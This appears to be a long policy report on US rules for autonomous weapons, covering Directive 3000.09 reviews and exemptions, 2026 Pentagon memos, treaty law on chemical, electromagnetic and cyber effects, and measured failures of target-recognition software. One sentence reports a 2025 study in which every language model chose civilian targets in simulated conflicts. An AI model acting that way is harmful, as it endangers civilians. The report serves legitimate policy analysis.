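1. Classification. The crew has chosen a type of launcher, not a particular group of them, so the munition is autonomous. It attacks with lethal force and defends nothing, so no exemption fits.
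2. Early design. Engineers build prototypes and fly them in experiments. They need no senior signature yet.
3. First review. The office sends its request to the under secretary for policy. The officials check that the time and area limits match what a commander would intend, that the munition breaks off if it cannot keep to them, and that the design accounts for the risk to other vehicles. A crane lorry may look a good deal like a launcher from above. Lawyers give a preliminary opinion.
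4. Testing. Testers set out decoys and cover real launchers with netting. They jam the munition and try to interfere with its software.
5. Second review. The officials look at the results, the training and the completed legal review. If all three approve, units can receive the munition.
6. A change. A year later, commanders want it to attack fuel lorries as well. This is a new target set in a setting with far more civilian lookalikes, so the officials should have to review it twice more.

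Suppose that at step two the engineers add a confirmation button. When the software finds a match, the munition sends a picture and keeps circling until an operator approves the target. The camera, recognition software and warhead are unchanged, but the operator now selects each target. That makes the munition semi-autonomous, so it no longer needs any of the six signatures. The office has to document the exemption before development and again before fielding. Testing, training and legal review go ahead as usual.

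Treating the two designs differently makes sense, because an operator with a clear picture may well notice the crane. However, the directive sets no minimum for picture quality or viewing time, so the munition stays exempt even if the operator looks at a blurred picture for only two seconds.

The button also depends on a radio link, which enemies can jam. If the engineers added a backup mode in which the munition attacks alone after losing contact, the exemption would lapse, because it covers only weapons without an intended autonomous mode. A unit could not add the mode later by itself either, because the directive forbids commanders to modify a weapon beyond the exempt classes without specific approval.

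### Is there a 2026 version?

Under NSPM-11, the Pentagon had until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and must review it every year after that. The White House wants the update to keep AI systems within the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, told clients that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

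The Pentagon seems not to have published a new version of the directive by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer describe the procedure the Pentagon follows.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. The revision gives some idea of where policy may go. It is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News read the revision and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

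According to that report, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions. The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

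A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

These statements can both be true, because the official spoke about the present and the chapter concerns the future, but in that case "always" can only mean "so far". The official did not define "critical operational decisions", and the claim about selecting targets is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, unless "AI" excludes older software that follows hand-written rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require what the official described, and it exempts some weapons that select their own targets from senior review. The statement is best read as describing current practice, which the department could change without breaking its published rules.

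The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for the effects of their attacks. The doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon, so a system of the kind it foresees would still need the senior reviews unless an exemption or a waiver applied.

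### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been shortening the ordinary approvals. He signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He told approving officials to reuse clearances another service has given for the same use, and to grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

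Hegseth then issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that senior officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone hub. The corrections mostly concern the lawyers' role. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the new version drops a sentence about coordinating "a fielding review" with another lawyer. The Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

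Many counter-drone weapons probably skip the senior review already. A jammer can qualify as non-lethal and non-kinetic, and a supervised gun that protects a base can qualify as local defence. For these weapons the ordinary safety, technical and legal reviews are the main checks, and those are the reviews the memo speeds up. An official who refuses a request now has to explain the decision in writing to a task force whose job is to get these weapons into use. The memo does tell commanders to weigh the danger of using a system as well as the danger of waiting. The department's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also states that the rules for operating counter-drone systems have not changed and that the memo authorises no compromise on public safety. ("Department of War"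 is the name the Trump administration uses for the Department of Defense.)

### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's 30 November timetable for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to discuss new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December and send the President a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The team aims to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

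The command does not exist yet, and sources disagree about whether Congress must authorise it. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* concludes that the President can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander and special budget powers may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 includes a similar command that would have its own authority over operational testing. It is unclear whether the final act will include that provision.

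The project's method of choosing weapons could strain the approval process. Its leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is operational use, so it requires fielding approval, unlike competitions and exercises. An autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes would therefore need its second set of signatures before its performance in combat could be judged. The leaders also want "a system built to adapt at scale". The more often units adapt their weapons to new targets and enemy tactics, the more often those weapons may need new reviews. The Pentagon could respond with more reviewers, broader initial approvals, frequent waivers or a looser directive.

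### What Congress learns

The annual defence acts require the Pentagon to give Congress information that it need not make public. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, so they should know if the department has issued a new version without announcing it. Section 1066 of the act for 2025 requires periodic reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 also appears to require notice of waivers.

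These duties keep legislators informed but give them no veto, and the public sees little of the information. More duties may follow. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

### How good is the review?

Supporters of the 2023 directive value it chiefly for making the review workable. The 2012 process was vague, and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) welcomed the flowchart and working group, which turned it into a procedure officials could follow. This matters for safety as well as speed because, as Scharre notes, nothing in the purchasing process before 2023 made anyone ask whether a weapon needed the review, so one could have gone unreviewed by oversight. The procedure also brings together officials with different interests, lets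 each of them refuse approval, and requires a decision before the weapon has hurt anyone. The exemptions let these officials concentrate on new kinds of weapon rather than defences that navies have used for decades.

Critics think the procedure serves the wrong purpose. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having a process but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, argues that it could make these weapons easier to develop. Breaking Defense also found no major new limits in the 2023 text. The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether an easier route to approval is a good thing, which depends on whether one thinks a careful military should have such weapons at all.

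Critics also object to the secrecy of the senior review. Human Rights Watch points out that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. An official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons, and DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon still would not do so that October. The Pentagon has a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since a list of weapons with autonomous modes would help an enemy decide which ones to jam or deceive. But outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have rejected many bad proposals or have never rejected any.

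The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 audit gives an indirect view of the work that reaches the reviewers. Of the 10 project officials it surveyed, six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, KJZZ reports. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The answers are still relevant because both senior reviews check consistency with those AI policies, and the fielding review requires monitoring. The division that helps to teach the policies had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

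The written procedure looks sound, but it is thinly staffed and outsiders cannot check the results. If the Pentagon published a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers, without naming the weapons, the public could see whether reviewers ever refuse a weapon, and an enemy would learn very little.

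## Which rules cover chemical, biological, electromagnetic and cyber effects?

Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons completely, whether a soldier or a computer program releases them. Most electromagnetic weapons are lawful, with the main exception being lasers that blind people, which a protocol prohibits. No weapons treaty specifically covers cyber operations, and Directive 3000.09 excludes them. Handing control to AI rarely affects whether a weapon is legal, but the rules are much less developed on what it does change, which is how mistakes happen and who has a chance to catch them.

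### Chemical and biological weapons

Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Members of the chemical convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. The main article of the biological convention covers developing, making and keeping biological weapons but does not mention using them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited their use in war, and the biological convention's members agreed in 1996 that their treaty effectively prohibits use too.

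The chemical and biological weapons conventions both define a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A disinfectant that is legal in a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon when someone loads it into a shell. Neither definition depends on who or what triggers the release. The duty falls on the state, so a government cannot escape it by leaving the decision to software. The chemical convention's definition also includes equipment specifically designed for use with chemical munitions, which would arguably cover a control program written for that use.

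American lists of risky AI mention these substances because a lot of lawful work involves them, and AI can do that work badly.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids riot-control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare" but permits them for law enforcement. The United States reads the ban narrowly. A 1975 executive order lets the President approve tear gas in war for defensive purposes that save lives, such as when attackers use civilians as a screen. Many other members of the convention disagree with this reading. In 2021, members also narrowed the law-enforcement exception by deciding that it does not cover aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

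Suppose software runs a tear-gas dispenser on a perimeter fence and releases the gas when its cameras detect people climbing over.

- At a federal detention centre, the convention allows the gas, and the budget office's memorandum would probably presume the AI to be high-impact.
- At an army base, Directive 3000.09 applies. The dispenser would need all six signatures, because the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force covers only equipment as a target.
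- If a city police force buys the dispenser, neither rule applies.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected in 2023 that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control. The high-impact category has since filled part of that gap for federal civilian agencies, but not for state and local police. The remaining gap is a weakness because an amount of "non-lethal" tear gas that clears an open yard can kill people in a closed corridor. An officer at the scene can see the corridor, but software may have no camera there.

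Both conventions also allow defensive research on detectors, protective equipment and treatments, although some of the knowledge it produces would help someone make a weapon. The White House framework of October 2024 addressed this problem by presuming AI to be high-impact when it controlled or significantly influenced the design, testing, management or disposal of sensitive materials that could be "unintentionally weaponizable". The framework included chemical and biological data, which are harder to keep track of than physical samples because anyone with access can copy them.

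The conventions do little about accidents. If a program that runs a defence laboratory's ventilation misreads a sensor and lets something escape, the country has probably broken neither convention, because nobody intended a hostile use. Workplace, environmental and laboratory safety rules apply instead. The high-impact category also applies if the laboratory belongs to a civilian agency.

Enforcement also differs between the two treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects plants that members declare. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001. Even a good inspectorate would struggle with AI, because a model that predicts toxicity looks much the same whether its owner wants to avoid toxic molecules or make them.

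### Jamming, microwaves and lasers

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out a signal a drone relies on, usually its operator's commands or satellite navigation. The drone works again once the noise stops, unless it has already crashed. A high-power microwave weapon sends a much stronger pulse that disrupts or burns out the drone's electronics. A laser heats one spot on the drone until a part fails, or dazzles its camera.

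All three suit drone defence because small drones are cheap and can arrive in large numbers. A missile may cost far more than the drone it destroys, and a gun runs out of shells, which also fall back to the ground. Electromagnetic weapons need only power, and their effect reaches the target almost instantly. But jamming a control link does nothing to a drone that flies itself. A laser engages one target at a time and works less well in bad weather. A microwave beam can stop several drones at once, but it also reaches anything else in its path.

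Jammers mostly hurt people indirectly. In 2012 a driver in New Jersey used a small illegal jammer to stop his employer from tracking his company vehicle, and the jammer interfered with a landing aid that engineers were testing at Newark airport. Microwaves can disrupt medical devices, and at some frequencies they heat skin. Lasers can burn or blind people, including those far behind the target or in the path of a reflection.

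Planners can probably predict these harms less well than blast damage. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, the annual report on targeting software for fiscal year 2025 from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes programs that estimate the effects of lasers, microwaves, electronic attack and cyber operations. But the more than 500 strike packages it counts are kinetic, and the multiyear collateral-damage tests measure effects such as blast pressure, cratering and flying debris. A bomb of a known size damages a known type of wall fairly consistently, whereas a jammer's effect on a nearby clinic depends on the clinic's equipment, which a targeting officer is unlikely to know.

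#### The ban on blinding lasers

States adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol bars its members from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of several combat functions.

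The ban protects only the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses, so it arguably does not cover a laser meant for someone looking through binoculars. It also does not cover temporary dazzling, or blindness as a side effect of a lawful use, such as damaging an enemy's optical equipment. For those uses, members must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people, including training their troops.

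Automatic aiming makes that duty harder to apply. Troops can learn not to point a laser at a face, but if software aims the laser, engineers have to build the precaution in beforehand, for example by making the laser not fire when a person is near the beam's path. The protocol does not mention software, but "all feasible precautions" is broad enough to include such a safeguard. A harder case is a system that its makers intend only for cameras but that might learn to target anything resembling a lens. A lawyer would then have to decide whether a weapon that regularly hits eyes is still "specifically designed" for something else.

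#### How the Pentagon's directive treats them

Directive 3000.09 applies to electromagnetic weapons, but many of them do not need the senior review because the directive exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Unlike the exemptions for defensive guns and missiles, this one does not require an operator to supervise the weapon, so even an unattended jammer can be exempt.

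The exemption makes sense for a device whose effects end when someone switches it off, but it is less convincing for one that can bring down an aircraft. The Pentagon's definition of a non-lethal weapon depends on what its designers and users intend, and the department has long accepted that such weapons sometimes kill.

The unsettled meaning of "kinetic" also matters here, because the Pentagon's catalogue of capabilities and Air Force doctrine classify lasers differently. An unattended laser that damages only equipment might qualify for the exemption under one definition but need six signatures under the other. The department could resolve this with one sentence in the glossary.

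### Cyber operations

Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon left cyber out of the directive because other policies already govern it. There are probably practical reasons too. The directive requires an attack to stay within a geographic area, which makes little sense for code that crosses borders in milliseconds. Its definition of an autonomous weapon would also cover much old software, since any hostile program that copies itself to every machine with a certain flaw selects its targets without an operator.

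The directive excludes cyber capabilities, but other laws still apply to them. Military lawyers review a cyber capability before the armed forces use it as a weapon. Federal law requires the Pentagon to send Congress the results of those reviews every quarter and normally to report the use of such a weapon within 48 hours. The public rules for cyber lack an equivalent of the directive's other requirements, such as limits on time and area, tests against an adversary who adapts, and senior approval specifically for autonomy.

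The October 2024 framework came closest to supplying one. The White House presumed AI to be high-impact if an agency used malicious software that was meant to let AI, without human oversight, do any of the following:

- write or rewrite code in a way that risked unintended behaviour;
- "spread autonomously";
- damage or disrupt critical infrastructure.

The entry still allowed an agency to use such software after assessing how it might fail, testing it in a realistic context and finding that the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It applied anywhere in the world, whereas the framework's entry on kinetic force applied mainly at home. It also applied to intelligence agencies, which the directive does not cover.

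Self-spreading code deserves separate treatment because its author can lose control of it. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It used no AI, yet it spread around the world, disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. A program that rewrote itself as it spread would be even harder to predict or recall.

The framework almost certainly lapsed in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the policy due to replace it in September has a similar entry. The Pentagon is increasingly interested in these tools. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a plan emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

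#### When is a cyber operation an attack?

International law uses "attack" in two senses. The first comes from the United Nations Charter, which allows a state to use force in self-defence after an "armed attack", meaning a grave use of force. Most governments accept that a cyber operation could qualify if its effects resembled those of a serious armed assault. Spying and minor disruption would not qualify.

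Once a war is under way, less is needed for an act to count as an "attack". The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Many of the rules that protect civilians, including the duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, apply only to attacks in this sense. The definition explicitly includes defence, so active defence is not exempt.

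Lawyers judge cyber operations by their effects, because code is not violent in itself. The *Tallinn Manual*, which an international group of experts wrote at NATO's invitation, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Operations that disable equipment without physically damaging it are harder to classify. Most of the manual's experts would count them as attacks if someone had to replace a component. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and includes any operation meant to disable a computer or network. France broadly agrees, while Israel has insisted on physical damage. If nobody expected a collision, an operation that shut down a city's tram signals for a week could therefore be an attack in the French view but not in the Israeli one.

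The threshold is the same when AI controls the operation, but the test is harder to apply. What an operation is "reasonably expected" to do depends on what the people who launch it can foresee. If they release software that chooses its own route and targets, they may honestly expect it to do very little. The better reading is that releasing code whose behaviour nobody can predict is unreasonable, but states have not agreed on this.

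Automated cyber defence that blocks hostile traffic on its owner's network is lawful and very common. Striking back at the source is riskier because intruders usually work through other people's computers, so an automatic response may hit, for example, a clinic in a neutral country. If a state responds to another state's unlawful act with measures that would otherwise be illegal, it must direct them at the state responsible, which analysts can take weeks to identify. It bears the consequences if it identifies the wrong one. American computer-crime law generally forbids private companies to strike back, but it exempts lawfully authorised government work.

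### A jammer beside a hospital

Suppose the airfield battery runs unattended with only its jammer switched on. A drone approaches, and the software labels it hostile. For one minute the battery jams the frequencies the drone uses for control and satellite navigation, and the drone crashes in a field. Two kilometres away, the wireless heart monitors on a hospital ward lose their connection, and a rescue helicopter flying to the hospital in low cloud loses satellite navigation.

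The jammer probably never had a senior review, because the exemption does not depend on who else is within range. The directive's other requirements still apply. The effects must stay within an area that matches the commander's intentions, which is difficult because radio noise spreads beyond the site. The Department of Defense's AI principles, which are included in the directive, also say that systems should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". A jammer has no sensor on the ward, so it can meet that requirement only if someone surveys the neighbourhood in advance or the hospital can reach the crew.

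The best chance to notice the hospital comes earlier, when the unit asks for permission to use the frequencies. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's September 2026 memo orders a review of how to speed up those requests. It also backs Project Spectrum Strike, which uses AI to automate the coordination and approval of federal radio use. This could help because software can check far more licensed transmitters than a clerk can, but a ward's heart monitors may not appear in any database of licences. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Moving a jammer from a desert base to one beside a hospital should count as such a change, if the people moving it recognise the risk.

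The corrected November memo gives officials a reason to hurry. In the copy that Vincent saw, Hegseth wrote, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions." The pressure comes from unauthorised drones that have repeatedly flown over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms.

In peacetime, domestic law governs the incident. Federal law bars the public from jamming but lets the Pentagon disable drones that threaten certain sites, in coordination with the aviation authorities where aircraft might be at risk. If a civilian agency owned the jammer, the danger to the helicopter would help make the AI high-impact, even if the drone could not have hurt anyone.

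In wartime, the answer depends partly on what the unit expects the drone to do. Lawyers have not traditionally treated jamming a radio as an attack. But if the unit expects the drone to crash, it expects physical damage, so the jamming is an attack and the unit must weigh the foreseeable harm to patients and the helicopter. If it expects the drone to fly home, the jamming is arguably not an attack, although the hospital loses its monitors either way. Armed forces must still respect and protect medical services in all their operations, whether or not the operation counts as an attack.

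The automatic mode matters mainly because it can repeat the same harm many times. Jamming costs almost nothing, so whoever configures the battery has little reason to make it cautious. Suppose it tracks 1,000 objects a month, of which five are hostile drones, and mislabels 2 per cent of the rest as hostile. For every five drones, it will jam about 20 birds and harmless aircraft, and each time the hospital may lose its monitors. An operator would probably hear about the problem after the first night and telephone the ward before jamming again, but unattended software will carry on until someone changes the settings.

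### The four effects compared

| Effect | Governing rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons but allows tear gas for law enforcement | Neither the federal AI memorandum nor the Pentagon's directive covers automated tear gas in the hands of state or local police |
| Biological | The Biological Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol ban the weapons but allow protective research | The convention has no inspectors, and a model or dataset may not reveal its owner's purpose |
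| Electromagnetic | The 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers; the law of war, radio law and Directive 3000.09 cover the rest | An unattended jammer can skip the Pentagon's senior review, whoever is within range |
| Cyber | The UN Charter and the law of war apply, and US military lawyers review cyber weapons | States disagree on whether disabling a system is an attack, and Directive 3000.09 has no public counterpart for cyber |

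## How does software that selects targets fail, and can testing find the failures?

Software that selects targets can mark something that is not a target or miss something that is. Most such programs score each object and count it as a target if the score is above a threshold that someone has set. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms. Testers can measure both kinds of error well under conditions they can reproduce. They have much more trouble predicting what the software will do in a new place or against an enemy who has studied it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, accuracy often fell steeply when conditions changed.

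### Misidentification

False alarms often occur because a harmless object looks like a weapon. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a firearm detector that mistook gun-shaped background objects for guns and missed a real gun because the picture was poor. A loitering munition makes the first kind of error when it mistakes a crane lorry for a rocket launcher, and accurate guidance then takes it to the wrong target.

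Software can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar images of vehicles, then repeated the training and testing with the vehicle blanked out of every image. On MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicle types used by researchers since the 1990s, the network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly with only a thin frame of ground left around the edge. Guessing would get 10%. On a newer collection covering 40 civilian models, it identified 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. The backgrounds evidently contained information that identified the vehicles.

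This makes high scores on the old collection hard to interpret. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports 98% accuracy for a model that answers questions about MSTAR pictures. That score could mean that the model recognises vehicles very well, or that it partly recognises the field they were standing in.

Unfamiliar objects cause another kind of misidentification. Shaya trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types taken at the viewing angle used in the test, and of ten other types taken only at an angle 45 degrees away. In the test, the network correctly identified 9.0% of the pictures of the ten types and assigned 89.5% to one of the other 30. It had no "unknown" option. Since it did fairly well on the 30 types (68.6% correct), an operator would have had little reason to distrust it.

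### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

Suppose software scans 10,000 people in a town, 100 of whom are fighters. It detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians. Only about 15% of the people it flags are fighters, even though it classifies about 95% of the town correctly.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% instead, the software marks about 10 civilians, and about 90% of the people it marks are fighters. The detection rate has much less influence. Software that found every fighter but kept the 5% false-alarm rate would raise the share of fighters only from 15% to 17%.

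| | 5% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.34% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms, only 10 fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 90 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Civilians marked | 495 | about 10 | about 34 | about 10 |
| Fighters as a share of those marked | 15% | 90% | 73% | 47% |

The last two columns show how easily the good result is lost. In the fourth, the same software moves to a town of the same size with only ten fighters, and more than half of the people it marks are civilians. In the third, the false-alarm rate is 3.4 times what the testers measured. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found errors this large in a study of drones that search for missing hikers. When they set a standard detector's threshold at one location to produce a chosen number of false alarms per picture, it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many at new locations.

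Published accuracy figures can understate the risk of false alarms because targets are usually far more common in test sets than in the real world. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) had a precision of 94.3%, the share of its detections that were real weapons, but about four in five test images contained a weapon. If only one in many thousands of images from a street camera showed a weapon, the same detector would have far more chances to raise a false alarm for each real weapon, and its precision would be much lower.

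The calculation assumes that someone knows who the 100 fighters are, but in practice the "correct" labels come from intelligence that may itself be wrong. It treats errors as if they fell on civilians at random, although software that relies on movements or phone contacts may flag taxi drivers far more often than bakers. It leaves out the people standing next to a correctly identified fighter. It also leaves out what happens after the software marks someone. If analysts check each mark independently, many of the 495 people wrongly marked may never be in danger, but if analysts mostly accept what the software proposes, the false-alarm rate comes close to the rate of wrongful attacks.

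### Conditions unlike the training data

A network is trained on pictures from particular places, seasons and cameras. When the pictures it processes in use differ from those, engineers call the difference a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that some cases are missing from both training and test data because they were too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. This is true of many of the cases that matter most in war.

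Radar recognition provides some of the clearest measurements of these failures. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced the collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models that Shaya later used. The best of ten recognition methods scored 96.4% when the training and test images came from the same mix of locations. When the methods were trained on scenes of sand and bare soil and tested on scenes of cities, factories and woodland, all ten scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. Changing the radar's frequency band lowered scores far less, and the best method still scored 89.2%.

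The accuracy of Shaya's own network fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on new ones. It was higher (30.8%) when the network was given only the vehicle, so the background that had helped before was now causing errors. Using a model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not fix the problem. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in training. With a fixed amount of training data, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45.

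These numbers don't predict how a military system would perform. Many of the 40 vehicles are similar cars, and telling two makes of car apart by radar is harder than telling a tank from a bus. An army would also try to train its software on scenes like the ones it expects to fight in.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to military use. The researchers work at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and at other European institutes and arms companies, including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. They ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, filmed from the ground in Norway and from the air in France. The detectors only had to find each object and label it a person or a vehicle. The best scored 29.3% on average precision, which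 rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. On small objects seen from the air, none exceeded 10% on a stricter version that also requires accurately drawn boxes around them. This slightly exaggerates the failure, because a box that left out a tank's gun barrel lost marks even though the detector had found the tank. None of the detectors had trained on military footage, and the researchers conclude that such training is still crucial.

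Training a model on the right vehicles does not necessarily help it in bad weather. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle covered with growing amounts of simulated rain or snow. Light retraining raised one version's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share of that accuracy it kept in snow, averaged over all amounts of snow, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after. A buyer who saw only the scores on clear pictures would not know that retraining had brought almost no improvement in snow.

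General-purpose models that process both images and text have similar weaknesses. *T-CLIP* (2026) found that standard CLIP ranked the right caption first for only about 0.3% of thermal images, which forces use at night. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on road scenes, and the three best, all commercial, labelled roughly 55% to 65% of objects correctly. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Better image recognition would not fix every fault, however. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every language model chose some civilian targets, and the choices got worse as the simulation went on.

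The drop is sometimes smaller. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 detectors for surface landmines. The best average precision was 90.8% on scenes like those in training and 79.9% on footage from another country, where the detector with that score still missed about a third of the mines. A different detector had ranked first on the familiar scenes, so a buyer relying on that ranking would have chosen the wrong one for the new country. Because losses range from about ten points to more than 70, testers cannot correct a benchmark score by subtracting a standard amount.

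### Deception and bad data

An enemy can use camouflage, decoys and jamming against software as well as people. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, lists resistance to jamming and to deliberately misleading inputs among the requirements for a usable system. Software that learns from examples may also respond to details that a person would not notice, so its weak points are hard to guess by looking at a picture.

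A failure rate is unreliable when an enemy is trying to deceive the software. A seeker might misread one lorry in a thousand because of an odd pattern of shadows. The risk is small while the pattern occurs by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can reproduce it on every lorry. The enemy may also want the software to fire, for example to waste missiles or to provoke an attack on civilians. The Pentagon's directive requires tests against an adaptive adversary, but that adversary can use only the tricks that testers think of.

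Software can recognise everything correctly and still fail because its information is old. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on several thousand real incidents analysed by their organisation, the American research centre CNA. The problems they describe include people walking into the target area after the last check, a civilian vehicle being mistaken for the one a force was tracking, and casualty estimates based on older images than the attack itself. An extra car beside a building may mean that a family has arrived since the older images were taken. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, list mission length and area among 13 categories of risk because the commander's earlier assessment may no longer hold if a weapon searches for too long or too widely.

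Bad data can also distort test results. Lekhak and colleagues found that two mine types had swapped labels in an earlier release of their landmine collection, in the part meant for testing new conditions. Correcting the labels raised the measured scores of one group of detectors by about 25 points, although the detectors had not changed. The error had understated how well these detectors worked, but a test would overstate performance if its labels repeated the software's own mistakes.

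### Interaction and repetition

Systems that work properly alone can fail when used together. Suppose the airfield battery jams a hostile drone, and the jamming also pushes a friendly supply drone off its approved route. A second battery, ten kilometres away, has orders to treat anything outside the approved routes as hostile, so it shoots the supply drone down. Both batteries worked as designed, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the problem. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, not counting larger groups or software changes.

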